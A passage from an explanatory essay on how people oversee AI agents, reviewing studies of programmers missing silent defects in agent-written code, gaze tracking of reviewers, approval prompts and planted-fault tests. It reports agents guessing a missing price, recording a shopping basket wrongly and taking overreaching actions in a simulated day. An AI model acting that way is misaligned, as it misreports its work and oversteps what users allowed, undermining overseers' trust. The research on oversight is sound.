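Participants were usually confident in the code they handed over whether or not it was faulty, so their confidence revealed very little about which code had defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. These may not be the same 34 failures in which they never produced evidence of the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second, after the feedback, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

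Programmers were similarly overconfident in a larger experiment with a simpler task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result lacks some property it should have. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

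One of the incorrect assertions was for a function that lists the numbers two lists share, each number once. The assertion worked on ordinary lists but rejected the right answer when the first list contained the same number twice. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it said that it was wrong. As with the silent defects in the refunds and the back-to-back classes, the mistake appears only if someone thinks of the right example.

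Ratings of thoroughness distinguished resolved defects from missed ones better than ratings of confidence did. In the coding agent experiment, participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average for the silent defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. Among the 16 people who resolved one and missed the other, the average difference was 0.93 points. However, participants gave these ratings at the end of the task, so those who had found a defect may have rated themselves as thorough because they had found it. Ratings given before they found the defect would be better evidence that people can tell when they are checking well.

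### What the gaze recordings showed

Participants averaged 147 fixations per minute on tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 167 on tasks where they missed it (P = 0.042). They also made fewer saccades when they resolved it (169 per minute compared with 197), and the saccades were shorter (7.1 degrees compared with 8.4). This pattern seems consistent with careful reading, in which the eyes move around the screen less.

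But these averages compare different people as well as different outcomes, and some people's eyes move more often than others' whatever they are doing. It is fairer to compare each person with themselves, which is possible for the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other. They made 7.4 *more* fixations per minute on the task they resolved (P = 0.008), the opposite of the whole-group result. The differences in the number and length of their saccades between the two tasks were no longer significant.

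Both results can be true if the people who resolve more defects also tend to make fewer fixations in general. Suppose that strong programmers make 140 fixations per minute when they resolve a defect and 133 when they miss one, and that weak programmers make 180 and 173. If strong programmers account for three of every four resolved defects and one of every four missed ones, the averages are 150 for resolved defects and 163 for missed ones. Success then goes with fewer fixations in the pooled figures, although every programmer makes seven more per minute when they succeed.

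Dissanayake and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for time on the task, round, task position and the fact that each person did more than one task. In this model, a higher fixation rate was associated with higher odds of resolving the defect (odds ratio 1.67, 95 per cent interval 0.87 to 3.22). The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no relationship, and the team concludes that these gaze measures are not a reliable sign of effective checking.

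The recordings may also have had gaps. Fixations and saccades alternate, so their numbers should be about equal, but the glasses recorded about 15 per cent more saccades than fixations. The software may have discarded some fixations as too short, or briefly lost track of the eyes.

A more basic limitation is that each gaze measure is an average over the whole task, including the time participants spent reading the requirements, writing to the agent, running tests and repairing any defect they found. The study did not measure how long anyone looked at the faulty line. Someone who never read the line that ignored refunds could have the same fixation rate as someone who studied it for ten seconds and decided it was right. The results therefore can't show which of the 43 failures were search, recognition or decision errors, or which type is most common among programmers.

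### Why resolved tasks took longer

Time spent on a task predicted whether participants would resolve a silent defect much better than gaze did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. In the statistical model, the odds ratio for time was 5.32, with an interval from 2.50 to 11.35.

Some of the extra five minutes must have been a result of finding the defect rather than a cause of it, because the recorded time included everything up to when participants handed over the code. Someone who found a defect still had to correct it, run the hidden tests again and perhaps try more examples, while someone who missed it was already finished.

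In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers had nothing to repair. They took an average of 123 seconds to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake, a difference of 27 per cent. If finding a silent defect also took 27 per cent longer than missing it, that would account for about a minute and a half of the five-minute difference. This suggests that repair could explain much of the difference, but the estimate is rough because judging one line is a different job from checking a whole function.

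The time participants spent without typing raises the same problem. It made up 62 per cent of their time on tasks they resolved and 43 per cent on tasks they didn't resolve. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking. By a rough calculation from the averages, about four of the five extra minutes passed without typing, so participants can't have spent most of the extra time rewriting code by hand. But they could have asked the agent for a repair in one short message, then waited for it and read the new version.

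The results from the six tasks also give reason not to treat time as a measure of care. Participants spent the least time on the billing task and resolved the most defects there, while they spent over two minutes longer on the class times task, where only one of 12 succeeded. The logs include the order and timing of participants' actions, so the researchers could compare how long people worked before first exposing the defect with how long others worked before handing over faulty code. This comparison would exclude repair time and show whether longer checking finds more defects.

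### People checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies that show whether people have the same trouble with a different kind of agent, one that looks things up and carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent keeps a trace, a step-by-step record of what it did and why, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

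In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket after failing to find it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, the participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

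In the second study, people used one of three summaries of the trace to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step, just as the billing code handled approved and cancelled charges correctly but got refunds wrong.

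The third study compared the usual trace with a new interface built around the checklist. The new interface listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements, with a symbol showing whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

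| Wrong answers | Usual trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when missed | 252 s | 234 s |
| Average confidence when caught (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when missed (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. As in the coding experiment, they often checked the wrong thing. Many checked the agent's arithmetic or whether its text matched the screenshots, which was easy to do, and missed a mistake elsewhere.

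High confidence was a less consistent finding. With the usual trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were unsure of it, rating their confidence at an average of 3.64 out of 7, slightly below the middle of the scale. With the new interface, the average was 4.82, higher than when they caught the error. The green ticks may explain this, because the researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. With so few answers, the size of the increase is very uncertain, and its interval only just excludes zero.

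Kaufman and colleagues found a similar effect when they put explanatory comments next to assertions. The comments did not improve programmers' judgement overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with a complete one.

The times in the third study exclude any repair, because the clock stopped when participants gave their verdict. With the usual trace, they took 8 per cent longer when they caught an error than when they missed it, and with the new interface they took slightly less time when they caught one. A timer that turned red after five minutes may have evened out the times, but the lack of a clear difference is another reason to doubt that the five extra minutes in the coding experiment were mostly spent looking for the defect.

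All of these experiments differ from ordinary work. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check more if the outcome mattered. But people in an experiment about checking probably expect mistakes more than they would at work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, several relied on the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, skimmed its summaries or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. There were exceptions, including one developer who reads and approves every line. Interviews can't show how many defects these habits let through, but they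 suggest that the participants who trusted the hidden tests were not behaving unusually.

Several of the developers pointed out that relying on tests works only if the tests are good. One thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the software should do. For the billing task, someone would have had to think of including a refund in the tests.

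## What a look at an approval request can show

In the coding experiments, people judged work that an agent had already finished. Many agents also ask for approval before taking certain actions. Suppose a developer tells an agent to clear a web shop's temporary files, which are in a folder called "tmp", but the agent asks to delete everything in "shop/uploads", which holds the customers' photographs. The word "uploads" is the decisive element, the part of the request that makes the action wrong. If the developer clicks "allow", there are three possible labels for her mistake under the sorting rule from radiology.

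| Gaze on "uploads" | Label | What may have happened | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search error | She read "delete" and clicked | Showing the folder name more prominently |
| 200 ms | Recognition error | Her eyes crossed the word, but she didn't notice that it was the wrong folder | Showing it next to the folder she had named |
| Two seconds | Decision error | She noticed the word and assumed that the uploads were temporary copies | Telling her what the folder contains |

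The labels are as uncertain here as in radiology. She might have looked at "uploads" for two seconds while thinking about something else.

### How much a look changes the odds

Radiology gives a rough idea of how often a reviewer who looks at a problem catches it. If readers miss 30 of 100 lesions, fixate 70 per cent of those they miss, as in the 1978 chest film study, and fixate every lesion they report, then they fixate 21 missed lesions and 70 reported ones, 91 in total. They therefore report 77 per cent of the lesions they fixate and none of the other nine.

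Without a gaze record, the chance that a reader reported a given lesion is 70 per cent. If she is known to have fixated it, the chance rises only to 77 per cent, but it falls to zero if she is known not to have. A fixation is weak evidence of reporting because readers also fixated most of the lesions they missed. Fixated lesions make up 91 of the 100, so their reporting rate has to be close to the overall rate, while the rate for the other nine can be very different.

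The next table changes only the share of missed lesions that readers fixated.

| Share of misses fixated | Lesions fixated | Chance of a report after a fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 100% |
| 50% | 85 | 82% |
| 70% | 91 | 77% |
| 90% | 97 | 72% |
| 100% | 100 | 70% |

If readers fixate every lesion they miss, a fixation carries no information about whether they will report a lesion. The zero chance of a report for unfixated lesions depends on a different assumption, that readers fixated every lesion they reported. In Donovan and Litchfield's experiment, about 4 per cent of the nodules that experts reported apparently had no recorded fixation. If the same were true of three of the 70 reported lesions here, the chance of a report would be 76 per cent after a fixation and 25 per cent without one. A few tracker errors, or a few lesions noticed in peripheral vision, would therefore greatly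 weaken the stronger of the two inferences, that a lesion without a fixation was not reported.

Someone auditing approvals wants to know how likely an approved action is to be harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the reviewer handles these as the radiologists handled the 100 lesions, refusing 70. Suppose also that the reviewer approves all 9,900 harmless requests and looks at the decisive element in 91 per cent of them. One in 331 approved actions is then harmful. The rate is one in 430 among those the reviewer approved after looking at the decisive element, and one in 100 among those approved without looking, which is the same as it would be without any review.

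Nobody knows the real figures for approvals, and they probably differ a lot between people. In the CT experiment with artificial lung nodules, one radiologist reported 47 per cent of the nodules that came near her gaze and another reported 83 per cent. The same gaze record would be much stronger evidence if it came from the second radiologist.

### Gaze on the faulty line of a program

The closest parallel to recording whether a reviewer looks at the decisive element of an approval request is research that records where programmers look while they search for a known bug. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, gave 21 programmers reports of up to eight real bugs in three large programs. The programmers had up to 30 minutes per bug to find the line that caused it by reading the code without running it. They gave a fully correct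 location in about 18 per cent of the tasks.

The unsuccessful programmers also fixated the faulty line but did not recognise the fault. Successful ones went back to the line, spent more time on it, or both. This suggests that how long someone looks is more informative than whether they looked, but successful programmers may have spent some of the extra time on the line after finding the fault. They had to type in the line number, which gave them a reason to look again, as radiologists have when they mark a nodule.

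Inattention doesn't seem to explain the failures. Every five minutes, the programmers answered a pop-up question about what they had just been thinking about, and about nine in ten answers were that they were focused on the task. The difficulty of the bugs is a better explanation. For example, one faulty line released the memory that held a device's record. The line looks normal, but the record held the program's only link to another block of memory, which the program could then never release. To see the mistake, a programmer had to consider the line together with code from another file.

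Reviewers look at nearly everything in a short program. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues had five students review six programs of 12 to 23 lines, each with one planted defect. The students looked at 73 per cent of the lines in the first 30 per cent of the review time, then concentrated on particular parts. Those who rushed the first pass tended to take longer to find the defect. With so few students, this result might reflect differences in skill, but it fits the idea that a reviewer needs to know what the whole program does before judging one line.

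In one of the planted defects, the program never set a variable to zero before adding to it. Because the instruction was missing, there was no faulty text for a reviewer to look at. Approval requests can have the same kind of fault, such as when an agent asks to replace a database without first making a copy. A researcher could draw a region around the place where the copying step belongs, but a reviewer might notice the omission while looking at another part of the screen.

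Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, compared students who found the error in short Java programs with those who didn't. Maps of where the two groups looked were almost alike, although the difference was statistically significant in two of the three exercises. The published statistics match a comparison of the map's 400 squares, not of the 30 students, so the significance tests are hard to interpret and can't establish whether a typical successful student looked longer at the error.

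A reviewer can also look for longer without any sign that she is checking more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but some passages had a label attributing them to an AI tool for some participants and not for others. With the label, participants spent about 15 seconds longer (60 per cent) on a 25-line passage and about five seconds longer on a six-line one. The length of their saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that the participants read no more thoroughly, though many said they had.

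Saccade length is an indirect measure of thoroughness. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra 15 seconds helped. Participants may have spent some of that time reading the label, which included the instruction that the AI tool had supposedly received. Seven participants said they checked the code against this instruction, and their eyes moved back and forth between the two. This movement is probably better evidence of evaluation than a long look at the code alone, because a reviewer has to compare an action with the instruction to know whether the action is right.

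Short looks don't prove that a reviewer was careless either. According to *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), more effective programmers made shorter fixations, returned to fewer parts of the code and had fixated only 69 per cent of its words and symbols by the end of a task. This seems to conflict with the result that successful bug finders go back to the faulty line, but both can be true if good programmers skip irrelevant code and return to the parts that matter. Ranking reviewers by total looking time could then put some of the best ones at the bottom.

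Other researchers combine gaze with signals from the body. *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* describes a system that predicts how well someone has reviewed code from their heart rate, pupil size, review time and how often they returned to each part of the code. *Analysis of review quality by using gaze data during document review* reports that blink rate was the best predictor of how many defects people found in requirements documents. Even if such systems work, someone has to train and check them on reviews where the defects are already known.

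### Warnings and permission requests

People often answer security prompts without considering them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites an experiment in which 53 per cent of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site and entered their passwords. Eye tracking can show in more detail what someone did before clicking. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one participant answered a cookie notice after reading two of its three button labels, and eye tracking confirmed that she never looked at the surrounding text. Another participant looked back and forth between two buttons, then read the text, and took over 35 seconds to answer.

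The same study shows that a person's answer to a warning doesn't reveal whether they read it. One participant read a warning about an unsafe website aloud before choosing the button that led back to safety. Another, still distracted by a conversation, chose the same button immediately without reading the warning.

Eye-tracking research does not yet cover agents' approval requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, write that nobody had studied how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents as they arise. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. About a third also said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports may overstate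 how carefully people review, since practitioners in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues described their reviews as more thorough than their eye movements suggested.

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, as evidence of approval fatigue. The approval rate alone can't show fatigue, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 93 per cent of the requests if 93 per cent of them were reasonable.

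### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

Approving an action resembles reading a scan in some ways. In both, the reviewer looks at a display, decides whether something is wrong and can look straight at the problem without recognising it. *Visual Expertise in Code Reviews* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2023) applied theories of how experts read images to the eye movements of 23 code reviewers. But the two tasks differ in several ways, most of which make a look at a request weaker evidence than a look at a lesion.

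A radiologist has to search a whole image, but an approval request shows one action, often in a line or two of text. If the interface also highlights the folder name, almost everyone will look at it. Nearly all the remaining mistakes will then be recognition and decision errors. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where a fixation carries no information. Better highlighting may therefore prevent some wrong approvals but make the gaze record less useful for judging the rest.

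This applies only if the highlight is in the right place. An interface might mark the word "delete" in red when the mistake is in the folder name. As with the wrongly placed boxes on chest films, a reviewer might then look at the mark and overlook the folder name, so search errors would still occur.

Another difference, which makes the gaze record more useful, is that people read text in order and their eye movements normally depend on its content, so the record contains more than a total dwell time. Smith and colleagues cite research in which readers' eye movements depended less on the content and difficulty of the text when their minds wandered. An eye tracker might therefore distinguish someone reading a long request from someone staring at it, but a ten-word request would provide much less data. A person can also read a request attentively, understand it and still not consider whether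 the action is a good idea.

The most serious difference is that the facts a reviewer needs may not be on the screen. In most of the radiology experiments, the lesion was somewhere in the image, even if it was too faint to see. A request to run a script called "cleanup" may show only the script's name and not the instruction inside it to delete the photographs. A reviewer could study every word of this request and still be unable to detect the problem. The sorting rule would misclassify her approval as a decision error, much as it would a miss of an invisible lesion.

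Two practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues describe this problem. One had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Another said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents (helper agents it starts itself) were doing. In such cases, a record of what the reviewer opened may be more useful than a record of her gaze. If she never opened the "cleanup" script and had not seen it before, she can't have checked what it does.

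Harmless approval requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, just as normal scans greatly outnumber cancers in screening, and careful and careless reviewers both approve harmless actions. If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, and researchers can then go back to the earlier image. Some harmful actions, such as deleting the photographs, are discovered quickly, but others, such as copying private data to the wrong place, may never be discovered.

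### What a gaze record could expose, and how reviewers might defeat it

The best argument for recording gaze is that it could show when a reviewer approves requests without reading them. If she approves 50 requests in an afternoon and her eyes never leave the "allow" button, she has not read them. A log of response times would reveal some of these cases, since nobody can read a paragraph in 300 ms. A gaze record would also reveal when a reviewer leaves a request open for a minute while reading her email, which the log would miss.

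Even this use needs an accurate tracker. On a screen 57 cm away, lines of text half a centimetre apart are half a degree apart, so an error of that size would place the reviewer's gaze on the wrong line. Smith and colleagues recalibrated their tracker between tasks because it drifted, but an office worker is unlikely to do this all day. The safest conclusions would come from many requests with no gaze anywhere on the text. If the tracker records no gaze on a single word, it may have made an error, or the reviewer may not have needed to look at that word.

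The main objection is that people who know an employer is scoring their gaze may learn to look without evaluating. A reviewer could rest her eyes on the folder name for a second before each click, with almost no effort. The studies described here don't test this objection, because none compared people whose gaze counted towards an assessment with people whose gaze did not. If the objection is right, requests that nobody considered would no longer stand out in the record, and it would lose its most useful evidence.

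Requiring reviewers to look might still help some of them, since someone who glances at "uploads" only because looking is required might notice that it is wrong. The calculation with 100 lesions can't show how often this would happen, because it describes looks that readers chose to make. Forced looks may be less productive, and they did not improve accuracy when Drew and Williams tested them.

### Testing reviewers with faulty requests

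Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A look or a click is not enough to show that a reviewer's oversight meets that standard. A more direct test is to include some requests that the organisers know to be faulty and count how many the reviewer refuses. The system has to block the faulty actions even if the reviewer approves them.

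Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. People either approved actions one at a time, relied on an AI model to review them, or wrote their own rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. People who could write rules mostly chose "ask me", which sent the decision back to the approval request. These results show, even without a gaze record, that people often failed to stop the agent.

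A fair test also needs harmless requests that resemble the faulty ones. In the web shop example, some requests would delete "shop/tmp" and others "shop/uploads". A reviewer who refuses every deletion would stop all the faulty requests without reading the folder names, but she would also refuse all the harmless ones. To tell them apart, she has to take account of the folder. The test should also include faults that are not visible in the request, such as an instruction inside a script, to find out whether reviewers look beyond the prompt.

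Small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who refuses all 20 faulty requests in a test could still miss up to about 14 per cent of similar ones in the long run, at 95 per cent confidence. Results also depend on the choice of faults, since some, like the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, are much harder to find than others. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because people find more targets when they expect more of them. Organisers can reduce this problem by spreading a few faulty requests over weeks of ordinary work, but a reliable result will then take longer.

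They could also stop the reviewer after some requests and ask which files the action would change, or why she allowed it. Her answer would show whether she had understood the action, which can't be learned from a correct approval of a harmless one. But the questions might make her read later requests more carefully, much as speaking aloud changed how radiologists searched chest films.

Gaze records would be most useful alongside such tests, because the sorting rule was designed for cases where researchers already know that someone has missed something. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 requests to delete the wrong folder and approves eight. If she never looked at the folder name in seven of those eight, the designers could try making the name more prominent. If she looked at it for two seconds each time, they should find out whether she knew what was in the folder.
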